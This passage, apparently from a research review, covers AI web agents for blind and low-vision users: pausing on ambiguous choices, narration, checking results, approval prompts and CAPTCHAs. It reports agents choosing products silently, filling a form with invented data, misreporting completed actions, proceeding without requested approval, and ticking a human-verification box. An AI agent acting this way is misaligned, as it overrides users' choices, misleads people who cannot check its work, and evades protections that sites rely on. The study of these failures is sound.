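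Morae, which Peng and colleagues built next, is a version of TaxyAI that runs on GPT-4o and pauses when it finds a choice that the user has not made. In the field study, TaxyAI had made such a choice itself. A participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on the website of Target, an American retailer, and TaxyAI searched, sorted by price and took the first result. Three drinks with different flavours and ratings shared the lowest price, and the agent did not mention the other two.

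At every step, Morae takes a simplified copy of the page's code and a screenshot, then divides its planned actions into critical and non-critical ones. An action is critical if it carries out a preference the user has stated, or if it uncovers information needed to tell whether the user has a choice to make. If the user wants the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, searching for it and sorting by price are both critical. If Morae asked the user to choose before sorting, it would offer drinks that were not the cheapest.

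The model next generates and answers questions about what might be ambiguous, such as whether several products share the lowest price or whether the command left out a quantity. Each answer is "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". Only a "yes" counts as an ambiguity, and one is enough to set an indicator, A, to 1. Another indicator, I, is 1 if Morae has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If it has recorded that three drinks cost the same but not their flavours, I is 0.

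A decision function then selects what to do:

| Situation at this step | Morae's next move |
|---|---|
| Critical actions remain | Carry them out |
| A = 1 and I = 1 | Pause and ask the user |
| A = 1 and I = 0 | Gather more details from the page |
| A = 0 | Continue with the plan |

For the sparkling water, Morae searches, sorts, finds the tie, collects the flavours and ratings, and stops. It plays a tone and builds a small form in its own panel, with a heading and radio buttons that the user can operate with a screen reader. For the flight with no date, the form would list the missing details and the defaults already on the page. Morae continues once the user has answered.

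The weak point is the model's interrogation of itself. If it overlooks the tie, A stays at 0 and the user hears nothing.

### What the pauses achieved

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required asking the user a question, and ran each task three times. They had developed the pausing rules on a separate set of 54 ambiguous tasks, so the test was fair, although every task came from the same four people. They compared Morae with Operator and with a simpler version of their own agent, whose only instruction about pausing was to do so when a preference was unclear.

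| | Simple instruction | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 18.0% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 33.1% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
| Overall success | 25.5% | 53.1% | 55.2% |
| Needed pauses made at the right step (recall) | 18.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Pauses that were right (precision) | 60.0% | 58.7% | 59.7% |

Telling a model to ask when uncertain helped little. Morae caught more of the choices than Operator did, but it missed three in ten, and four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or too early.

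In the overall figures, a task that needed a pause counted as a success if the agent stopped at the right step, whether or not it finished the task. Morae's lead of 2.1 points also depends on an even split between tasks that needed a pause and tasks that didn't. On these figures, Operator would lead if fewer than about 42% of tasks needed a pause. In the field study, 38% of the tasks that the agent reported complete needed one.

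That still doesn't make Operator the better choice for a blind shopper, because a choice the agent makes without telling the customer may leave them with the wrong ticket, while an unnecessary question only wastes a little time. Morae's lower score on tasks that needed no pause is a more serious objection if Morae botched those tasks than if it merely interrupted the user, but the published figures don't distinguish between the two.

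Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI for tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs, such as adding the highest-rated beer to the basket or inserting page numbers. All ten preferred Morae. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with it, against 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI, and made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0, against 3.0 and 1.9). But Morae was the slowest, at 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI.

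Peng and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much people's choices varied. Entropy is zero when everyone ends up with the same option and rises as the choices spread out. It was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. People given the same task evidently wanted different things, but TaxyAI gave nearly all of them the same option.

The researchers drew these tasks from their own test set, so the study favoured an agent built to notice choices. The extra questions would help less with a repeat grocery order, where nothing is left to decide. Participants disagreed about how often an agent should stop. One was happy to let it proceed alone but expected others to want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

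More recent work trains the model to decide when to consult the user. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), an automatic judge checks example tasks for "critical points", where the agent should have consulted the user before acting. The judge uses the original request and screenshots of the pages, partly to check whether the user had supplied everything a form required. Developers can then discard examples in which the agent continued without asking. A model trained this way might ask at better moments than one following Morae's written rules, but a screen-reader user would still need to be able to answer its questions.

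### An engineer tries Comet

In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti describe watching a computer engineer use Comet by voice for the first time at the end of May 2026. He was 31, was blind in his right eye, and had very little sight in his left. He normally enlarges the screen and inverts its colours, and he doesn't use speech output.

Comet played a sound when it was ready to listen, but gave no audible sign of progress while it worked. During one long wait, the engineer inferred that it was still busy because he could just make out the coloured animation and knew that such systems can take a while, but a blind person new to such systems would have had neither clue.

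His task on a shopping site was to find and configure a product. Comet failed to mention one of the options and chose for him, just as TaxyAI had done with the sparkling water. On a public-administration website, it filled in a form with invented data and did not ask him to confirm it. This is worse than the behaviour in Peng and colleagues' field study, where the agent left missing details blank or kept the defaults, because a blank field will often produce an error message, while plausible invented data may go through.

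The engineer remained optimistic and thought developers could fix the faults by working with users. He liked how naturally he could talk to Comet and how it adjusted the amount of detail to his needs. The faults occurred in a commercial product in 2026, well after Peng and colleagues had described the same problem, but a single session with a technical expert can't show how common they are.

### What to say while the agent works

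Morae plays sounds as it works so that users aren't left in silence: a click when it presses something, typing when it enters text, a tone when it needs an answer, and another sound when an action succeeds. Participants rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for Operator. One participant wanted to change the sounds, and another suggested adding vibration.

Sounds signal that something has happened, but not what. The blind participants in the three-week OLLA study by Kodandaram, Ashok and colleagues wanted the agent to explain what had changed after an action. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues saw in their recordings that blind people doing a task themselves listen for words such as "Saved", "Submitted" or "Added to cart" before moving on. An agent could pass on those words from the page, which would be better evidence that the job is done than a message of its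 own.

Too much narration is also a problem, because a listener can't skim it. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who had asked AI for technical help complained that its answers were long even when they had asked for short ones. They had to carry out each instruction, wait for the screen reader, and often go back over their steps to check that nothing had broken, which could take minutes rather than the seconds a sighted person would need.

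Patapati's NeXUI benchmark tests how well an agent narrates its work, using 225 tasks on 16 interfaces. The agent must explain each step in words that make sense without the screen, and must not claim that something has changed before the change is visible. After clicking "Save", for example, it should say that it is saving, and say that it has saved only once the page confirms it. Some tasks should end with the agent stopping and handing control back to the user.

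| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44% | 0.74 |

These results come from only 25 of the tasks. All three models are versions of Google's lighter Flash model, and they received text descriptions of the pages without screenshots. The benchmark also accepts only one sequence of actions per task, so an agent that finds another valid route fails. Automatic scoring can establish whether an explanation matches the page, but it would take a study with users to learn whether blind listeners find it clear or would want to hear it repeatedly during a checkout.

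### Checking the result

An agent that narrates its steps well may still misreport the result. Peng and colleagues describe a case in which Operator reported changing a slide's background to purple when it had made it light blue. A sighted person would notice at once. A blind user's simplest independent check is to open the basket or the confirmation email and read it with their own screen reader. This works well for an order, because the shop's record doesn't depend on the agent's account. It works less well if the basket page is as inaccessible as the page that led the customer to use an agent, and a screen reader can't confirm a slide's colour unless the program also gives the colour in text.

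People who use AI to describe images already live with this problem. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of such tools. Sixty-one of them (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. The researchers suggest this is because blind users can't check the description by looking, and some rely on it for riskier things, such as financial and medical documents. Blind and low-vision users probably also met many more errors because they used the tools more often: about half used them every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The survey covered descriptions rather than agents, but blind users have to trust an agent's report that a form is correct in the same way.

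One respondent had used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader could not read. It gave wrong information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, which the respondent discovered only by checking with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI said to chew four tablets twice a day. That answer was obviously wrong, but an error in how many times a day to apply the medication might have gone unnoticed.

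People who can't see the screen often rely on background knowledge to catch an agent's mistakes. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one participant knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong measurement, though the system had given no warning. A regular customer may notice that the weekly shop costs twice as much as usual. This safeguard is weakest when people ask for help with things they don't know well, as they often do. Features that explain AI's output could help, but Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) note in *Misfitting With AI* that earlier research on such explanations had mostly studied sighted people and produced features that rely on vision.

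#### A second model

After a task, Morae lets the user request a check by a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Peng and colleagues don't report how often that check is right. The best evidence on automatic checkers comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, in which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Microsoft Research for testing and training agents.

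The checker first writes criteria using only the user's request, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then searches all the screenshots for the ones most relevant to each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's report, the checker goes by the screenshot. A separate pass looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty added to the basket.

Rosset and colleagues compared the new checker's verdicts with human judgments on two sets of tasks. The checker passed 1% of the tasks that people judged failures in one set and 8% in the other, while WebVoyager's older checker passed 45% and 60%. But the new checker also rejected about a third of the tasks that people judged successful.

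That trade-off works better for training an agent than for shopping with one. Suppose an agent gets 80 out of 100 orders right. With the error rates from the second set, the checker would miss about two of the 20 bad orders but raise false alarms on about 25 of the good ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A customer who believed a false alarm might place the same order again. A warning is more useful if it gives the evidence, such as two cartons in the basket instead of one, because the customer can then check that line with a screen reader.

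People who can see the screen can miss failures too. After reading the checker's reasoning, the human judges in one of the two sets changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always because the reasoning revealed a failure they had missed.

#### Showing where models disagree

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that collects nine descriptions of the same image, three from each of three models. It then summarises where the descriptions agree, where they conflict, and which details appear only once. In a study, 15 blind and low-vision participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims with this method than with a single description. Eleven of them liked the structured summary best of all the formats.

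The same format could work for an agent's report. If all the descriptions of a basket agree on the delivery time but differ on the size of the milk, the customer knows which line to check. However, nobody in this study was checking an agent's work. Agreement doesn't prove that the descriptions are right, since models can make the same mistake, and a misleading picture on the page could make all nine wrong. Participants also came to see the descriptions as less reliable overall, which is good if they had trusted them too much but could lead people to doubt correct information.

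#### Undo and human help

Peng and colleagues recommend ending a task with a question such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" and a link to the change. Blind participants in *A11y-CUA* also wanted an easy way to undo the agent's work. Undo works for documents, calendars and shopping baskets, where the earlier state can be restored. The user still needs to know what changed to decide whether to undo it. One participant in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* described sometimes undoing a step "just to be sure", which wastes the work when the step was right. A payment or sent message may be impossible to undo, so the user has to check it beforehand.

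Having a person check the tax form worked, but many people would rather not show such papers to someone else. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI if the tool shared the images with a technology company. Most agents send the page to such a company, so a blind taxpayer who wants both an agent's help and a reliable check may have to show the form to both the company and another person.

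## Which actions should wait for the user's approval

An approval is the user's explicit yes to a specific action before the agent takes it. It differs from an answer about preferences, which gives the agent information it lacks. For example, the Morae agent built by Peng and colleagues asks the customer which flavour to buy when it finds three equally cheap drinks. An agent that knows exactly which drinks to order and where to send them may still need permission to spend the money. An agent can ask for both in one pause, but a customer who has chosen a flavour has not agreed to a delivery charge that appears two pages later.

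Approvals make most sense for actions that cost money, bind the user legally, disclose private information or are hard to undo. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI used a similar test for Operator, sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes freely but needed confirmation to buy them, because buying the wrong pair would be a nuisance.

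### What the agent makers require

OpenAI's current web agent is part of ChatGPT Work, which replaced the company's older agent mode in July 2026, according to the software vendor Spur. It uses a browser on a remote computer. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent asks in the chat before any action that could be hard to reverse or could commit the user financially or legally. Permission to open a website is separate, so even if a user allows every site in advance, the agent should still ask before paying on one of them.

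Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes for the company's browser extension. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, the default in the newer side panel, it screens its own actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks only when it needs to. In Skip mode, it works without pausing and nothing screens its actions. Some actions, including purchases, are prohibited in all three modes.

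Google's auto browse agent works in the user's own copy of Chrome. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* distinguishes steps the user should confirm from steps the user may have to take over.

| Action | ChatGPT Work | Claude in Chrome | Chrome auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or paying | Asks in the chat | Never does it | Asks, or leaves the last step to the user |
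| Sending a message | Asks if it is hard to reverse or commits the user | Depends on the mode | Asks |
| Deleting | Asks if it is hard to reverse | Never deletes permanently | Asks before changing the user's data |
| Signing in | User types the password into a secure form | Asks before entering sensitive information | Asks before using a saved password |
| Creating an account | Asks | Never does it | May leave it to the user |

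The companies describe much of this as what they designed the agent to do and do not guarantee it. Google, for example, writes that its agent "aims to" ask. But 9to5Google reports that Chrome compares addresses with a fixed list of sensitive banking and medical sites, so the request for confirmation on those sites does not depend on the model's judgment.

OpenAI's older agent also had a "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The instructions for the new cloud browser don't mention a watch mode, and a task can continue after the user has closed the computer. Google doesn't require users to watch its agent either, but it calls monitoring the most important protection, which a blind user can't do by watching the tab. It also holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

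The differences matter most when placing an order. If Claude fills the grocer's basket, the customer still has to place the order themselves, perhaps using the same unlabelled button that led them to use an agent. Auto browse can also stop and leave a step to the user. A rule meant to protect customers then prevents some of them from buying anything. ChatGPT Work comes closest to completing a purchase after the user types yes, although OpenAI warns that the user may still have to finish some transactions.

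### When asking is worth the time

A simple rule can show when an interruption pays for itself. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the companies. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user catches the error when asked, L is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and c is the burden of asking. The left-hand side is the average loss that one prompt prevents.

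Suppose that 2% of an agent's purchases are wrong, that the customer catches every error when asked, and that the customer's time is worth $20 an hour. A customer who answers a prompt in 3 seconds spends about 1.7 cents of time. Dividing that by the 2% error rate shows that asking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $0.83. A switch user might need six steps of 15 seconds each to reach the prompt and answer it. Those 90 seconds are worth 50 cents, which raises the threshold to $25. If customers catch only half the errors, the two thresholds double to about $1.67 and $50.

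On these numbers, an agent should ask the first customer before buying a $4 carton of milk, but not the switch user. However, L also depends on the person, because cancelling a wrong order is slow with a switch too. Spending 20 minutes on a cancellation adds nearly $7 to the switch user's loss. The agent's reliability matters just as much. If 20% of purchases are wrong instead of 2%, the switch user's break-even loss falls from $25 to $2.50.

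### Losses that money doesn't measure

The rule works for groceries because the loss from a wrong carton can be measured in money. It fails for health, where any dollar figure for a wrong dose or a missed appointment would be invented. It also fails for legal declarations, such as a signature on a benefits claim, because the person signing needs to know what they are vouching for even if the agent never makes a mistake.

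An agent may copy a customer's diagnosis into a form perfectly, so p, the probability of a mistake, is zero as far as accuracy goes, but the customer may not have wanted the shop to know the diagnosis. A refund can't undo that disclosure. When a mistake harms someone else, such as a colleague who receives a confidential email, a user who counts only their own losses will set L, the loss from a mistake, too low.

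A list of actions handles these cases better than a formula. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, had the most detailed list in its mid-2026 version:

- The user must take over to complete a password change or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, pays, sends a message, represents the user to anyone else, or takes an action concerning medical care.
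- Permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading a file, or sharing specific data that the user has approved for that purpose.

The same guide treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, even before the agent presses "Submit". This is sensible, because some pages transmit each field as the user fills it in.

### How often people catch the mistake

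In the worked example, d started at 100%. The measured rates are a good deal lower.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The instructions called for 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions, or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them allowed each of those three examples, and 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some presumably found the call helpful, so the 59.6% doesn't purely measure how often people caught errors.

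The same people refused about 6% of the actions that the task did require. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, then at those two rates users would mistakenly refuse roughly five actions for every error they catch. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a wrong purchase, but it makes a user who is already slow repeat the process. The 18 prompts took 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds each. At 90 seconds each, they would take 27 minutes.

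A much larger study found a much lower rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the break-even losses in the example rise to about $6 for the 3-second approval and $184 for the 90-second one. At 5%, they are $17 and $500.

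Those testers' own files were not at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify a product change, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic an estimate for people spending their own money. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he points out that the check still misses 11%. The check is also designed to catch destructive commands, not mistakes such as ordering the wrong size of milk.

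Ordinary errors can be hard to spot even when users don't face many prompts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology company a web agent that displayed its plan, its steps and a live view of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six people noticed. The researchers later tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 participants, whose confidence stayed level between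 tasks while their success at finding hidden defects varied widely.

None of these studies focused on disabled people. A screen-reader user hears a prompt from beginning to end, which might make them more careful than someone who glances at it, but they can't glance at the basket behind it to compare.

### How much to ask

After using OLLA for three weeks, the blind participants told Kodandaram and colleagues that they wanted to stay involved when a task was ambiguous, had consequences or was difficult to check. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." They were most concerned about actions that are hard to undo, including changes to settings and files, deletions, and anything involving sensitive information. They wanted the agent to explain what it was about to do, ask for any missing information, and let them approve, modify or stop the action.

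That is a request for prompts only before important clicks. The eight participants had also just used an agent that completed only about half of their commands, and they might want fewer prompts from a better one.

Blind users have good reason to want more approval prompts than sighted users, because a prompt may be their only chance to notice a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone watching the screen can approve actions automatically and interrupt when something goes wrong, but a blind user may get no sign that an interruption is needed.

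One argument for fewer prompts is that answering them takes effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises agent design for making users supervise the software while pursuing their own goal. For someone with limited hand movement, that supervision can use up the energy that delegation was supposed to save. Another argument is independence. A customer who has to keep confirming trivial steps hasn't really delegated the shopping, and adults are entitled to risk getting the wrong milk if they would rather not be asked.

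Equal treatment is another reason to limit approval prompts. Anthropic's ban on purchases applies to everyone, but a customer who can use a mouse can place the order quickly, while another may need a relative's help. Adding prompts only for disabled users would be worse, since it would mean deciding for them how much risk they may take. The fairest arrangement is probably to base the defaults on the action and let each user adjust them, with fewer prompts for small refundable purchases and more for anything that user finds difficult to check. An agent that asked everyone about every step would most burden people who need longer to respond and, if the fatigue figures are even roughly right, wouldn't protect them well.

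### Making approval easier

#### Fewer prompts

Five approvals at 90 seconds each would take seven and a half minutes of the grocer's ten-minute delivery hold. One prompt covering the basket, substitutions, slot, address and total might take two minutes. OpenAI's mid-2026 guide advises developers to group risky actions that are imminent and well defined, but not to include unclear future steps. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study liked having several questions in one interruption. In Anthropic's coding data, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

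OpenAI also advises asking as late as possible, just before the risky step. This is awkward for a user who responds slowly, because the shop's time limit may already have started by then. The agent could instead ask the user to approve the basket before it reserves the delivery slot, then ask at the end only about the total and anything that has changed.

A spending limit lets the agent make small purchases without asking for approval. For example, a customer might let it spend up to $60 a week at one grocer. This caps the loss if something other than the agent enforces the limit, but the agent could still spend the $60 on the wrong groceries.

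Users can also set standing permissions for other actions. The settings in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from asking every time, through allowing the agent to read or take low-risk actions, to allowing everything. Yan tested a simpler version in which one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. The rules were seldom at fault, since people had been asked about 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead and had approved them.

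The time saved in Yan's study was too small to be reliable, but someone who needs 90 seconds per prompt would save more than ten minutes, not counting set-up. Narrower rules, which Yan didn't test, might also settle more decisions in advance. "Spend money" covers both the weekly milk and a stranger's invoice, so "ask" is a reasonable choice. A user might readily choose "allow" for items they have bought before, from the same shop and below a set price.

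Overly broad permissions are the obvious danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user's settings had let the agent act without asking. Frequent prompts push people towards such settings. Claude's side panel offers "Allow all for this website" beside "Allow this time only", and the first option is most tempting to a user who needs another 90 seconds of scanning to answer each prompt.

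#### More time to answer

An agent can also prefer actions that the user can reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and execution in stages. An agent might draft an email and tell the user that it will send it in an hour unless they object. This lets the user review the draft at a convenient time, but it also treats silence as consent, which is acceptable for a routine reply but not for a payment the user may not know about. The delay also has to suit the person, because an "Undo" button that disappears after ten seconds is useless to someone who needs 90 seconds to reach it.

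For the same reason, an approval prompt should not expire quickly, and the agent should treat no answer as a refusal. ChatGPT Work pauses until the user replies. OpenAI's older agent could in some cases go ahead without the feedback it had requested, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. If the shop's hold on a delivery slot runs out while an agent waits, the agent should keep the basket and look for another slot so that the user doesn't have to start again.

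#### A prompt the user can check and answer

The approval prompt has to work with assistive technology. A screen reader should announce it, and keyboard focus should not land on "Approve", where a stray press of the space bar could place the order. Buttons need clearly different names, because the voice command "click Allow" may match both of Claude's "Allow" options. Users should also be able to change an action's details before approving it. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted more than a choice between accepting and rejecting. According to the Singapore document, Amazon's Bedrock agents can already return control to a person, who edits the action before it continues.

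The wording of an approval prompt matters as much as its buttons. In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A prompt that read "Click button 14?" on a checkout page would be no clearer. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to state what private data the agent will share, who will receive it and why.

The approval prompt should take its details directly from the page rather than from the agent's summary. One person ordering pizza in the aquarium study read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed it, but the basket held only two. Ordinary software could copy the items, quantities, address and total from the checkout page into the prompt, then point out any difference from the request: "You asked for two cartons. The basket contains one." If the page shows the total only as an image, the prompt should warn that the agent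 read it from there. Copied text can still mislead if the page is hostile, but copying avoids errors in the agent's own account.

The page can also change between the approval and the click. Sample code in the latest version of OpenAI's developer guide therefore rechecks the target immediately before clicking, then checks the page before reporting success. A shopping agent could recheck the price in the same way. If the customer approved $58 and the total is now $63, the agent should ask again.

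## CAPTCHAs and other tests that a visitor is human

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell human visitors from automated ones, for example by asking them to select every square in a grid of photographs that contains a traffic light. An agent can encounter one even after it has filled an online grocery basket correctly and got the customer's approval. CAPTCHAs stop many blind customers whether or not they use an agent. Using an agent adds another difficulty, because the agent is an automated visitor, which the test is meant to detect.

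### What the tests protect

Software can open thousands of email accounts to send spam, copy a whole website, or buy up concert tickets before most people can complete an order. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea behind CAPTCHAs as economic. The site sets a task that is easy for a person but hard for software, which makes large-scale abuse expensive.

A test that a visitor is human can work even if software sometimes passes it. Suppose a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each fake account. If getting past the test costs a cent each time, the spammer loses money, while a real customer has to pass only once. Site operators worry about cheap AI because it could bring the cost of passing below a tenth of a cent, and the test would then no longer deter the spammer.

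CAPTCHAs also burden some real customers much more than others. W3C's draft *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) cites an estimate by the web-services company Cloudflare that people take an average of 32 seconds to complete a CAPTCHA. Someone who needs 15 seconds for each click would spend 75 seconds selecting four squares and pressing "Verify", and a mistake would usually mean starting again with a new grid. In a 2017 WebAIM survey, screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the second most problematic thing on the web, after Adobe Flash, a multimedia plug-in that browsers no longer support.

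### Who each kind of test shuts out

#### Pictures and sound

To pass a visual CAPTCHA, a visitor must read distorted letters or pick out matching pictures. A screen reader can't help, because a text description of the answer would also be readable by bots. WCAG therefore lets sites leave the answer out of the description, but they must label the image as a CAPTCHA and offer a version that uses another sense. (WCAG has separate rules for logins, which the next section covers.) Distorted letters also stop many people with low vision, dyslexia or other learning disabilities. Puzzles that require dragging a piece into place exclude people who can't use a mouse.

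The usual alternative to a visual CAPTCHA is a recording of numbers or words, often with noise over it. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), 63 people tried audio CAPTCHAs already in use and passed an average of 61.9% on the first attempt. One kind of AI system passed 42% of them and another passed 50%. Adding noise to make the tests harder for AI would also make them harder for people.

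Some of the difficulty of audio CAPTCHAs comes from the playback controls rather than the recording. A blind person's screen reader may speak each character they type while the next one is playing. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, found that blind participants passed 43% of audio tests on the first try and took 51 seconds on average. Sighted participants passed nearly 80% of visual tests and took about ten seconds. When they let people control the playback without leaving the answer box, blind participants' success rate rose to 68.5% with the same recordings.

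Google's audio test works with the major screen readers, and visitors can download the recording, according to Google Cloud. But a site can't offer the audio test first, so everyone starts with the pictures and has to find the button that switches to sound.

Deafblind people can use neither picture nor sound CAPTCHAs. Many of them read the web through a braille display, which can show text but not a photograph or a noisy recording. A site that offers both kinds can satisfy WCAG's rule on CAPTCHAs and still block them.

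#### A question in words

Text questions work with a braille display, and visitors can answer them with any keyboard or speech program that can enter text. One example from hCaptcha, which supplies CAPTCHAs to other websites, is "What object can give the time?" The answer is "clock". Such questions are harder for people with language or cognitive disabilities and for anyone who doesn't know the language, so W3C recommends offering several types of puzzle.

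A language model can answer a question about clocks, so the protection has to come from something else. hCaptcha says it has added defences that detect such models.

#### Scoring the visitor's behaviour

Some services show a puzzle only when a visitor seems suspicious. They estimate how likely the visitor is to be human from signals such as mouse movements, click timing and browser characteristics, which Tom's Hardware lists in an article about Cloudflare's system. Most people see nothing, or only a box to tick. W3C prefers this approach when it works because nobody has to see, hear or solve anything.

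Tests that judge visitors by their behaviour can fail people who use a computer in an unusual way. Someone who works from the keyboard produces few mouse movements. A switch user's clicks may come at suspiciously regular intervals, because the highlight that steps through the options on screen moves at a fixed pace. W3C describes widespread reports that people navigating by keyboard could no longer get past the tick box in Google's reCAPTCHA, then the dominant service, and received a visual puzzle instead. Some were also refused the audio version and told that their computer might be sending automated queries.

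W3C's own trials on Google's demonstration page mostly succeeded, and its draft, now five years old, gives no figure for how often real users got stuck. Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* makes a similar complaint about a newer version of reCAPTCHA, but Friendly Captcha sells a competing product. The explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how many disabled people these systems misclassify.

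Scoring also reduces visitors' privacy. The signals that make a switch user look automated could reveal a disability, which many people prefer to disclose only when they choose. InfoQ (2026) reports that websites using reCAPTCHA have taken over from Google the responsibility for deciding how their visitors' personal data is used.

#### Vouching by a device

In device attestation, a phone or security key provides cryptographic evidence that it is a genuine product. Google added a test of this kind in April 2026 with Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*). A visitor who looks suspicious sees a QR code, scans it with a phone and confirms. The phone does the check in a protected part of its hardware.

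In Google's test, visitors scan an on-screen code with their phone instead of identifying traffic lights in pictures. A blind visitor has to aim the camera at a code they can't see, and someone with limited hand movement has to hold the phone up to the screen. The phone must be an Android device with recent Google software or an iPhone running iOS 16 or later. CyberInsider reports criticism that this requirement excludes people who use privacy-focused versions of Android. Visitors already browsing on their phone get a button instead of a code, which helps a blind customer who shops on a phone but not one whose agent is working on a laptop.

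### When the agent meets the test

Agent makers mostly leave CAPTCHAs to the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from bypassing them, and the company's permissions guide lists "bypassing bot authorizations" among the actions Claude cannot take. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that a CAPTCHA might stop a task in ChatGPT's cloud browser, and that ChatGPT could then return the page to the user for review. Google's auto browse notifies users when they need to complete a step themselves, which presumably includes solving a CAPTCHA.

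By contrast, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent ticked a "verify you are human" box by itself, according to a 2025 Tom's Hardware report. Current models can pass many CAPTCHAs, some faster than people, but *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes one that stumped Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In a handover, the agent stops and asks the user to do a step themselves. When the step is a CAPTCHA, a sighted user can select the traffic lights and let the agent continue, but a blind user may be unable to do this. If the page is open on a remote computer, as with OpenAI's Operator, the user's screen reader can't reach the button for the audio version. Using an agent may also trigger more tests, because software that looks for automated behaviour will often detect the agent.

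The grocer has good reasons not to let the agent solve the puzzle. Its website can't distinguish an agent buying milk for a blind customer from one of a thousand copies reserving every Friday evening delivery slot for resale. If software can pass the test for a fraction of a cent, resellers can use it too, and the customers who lose their slots include disabled people who depend on deliveries. It doesn't help if the agent states that it is working for a disabled person, since anyone can program an agent to say that.

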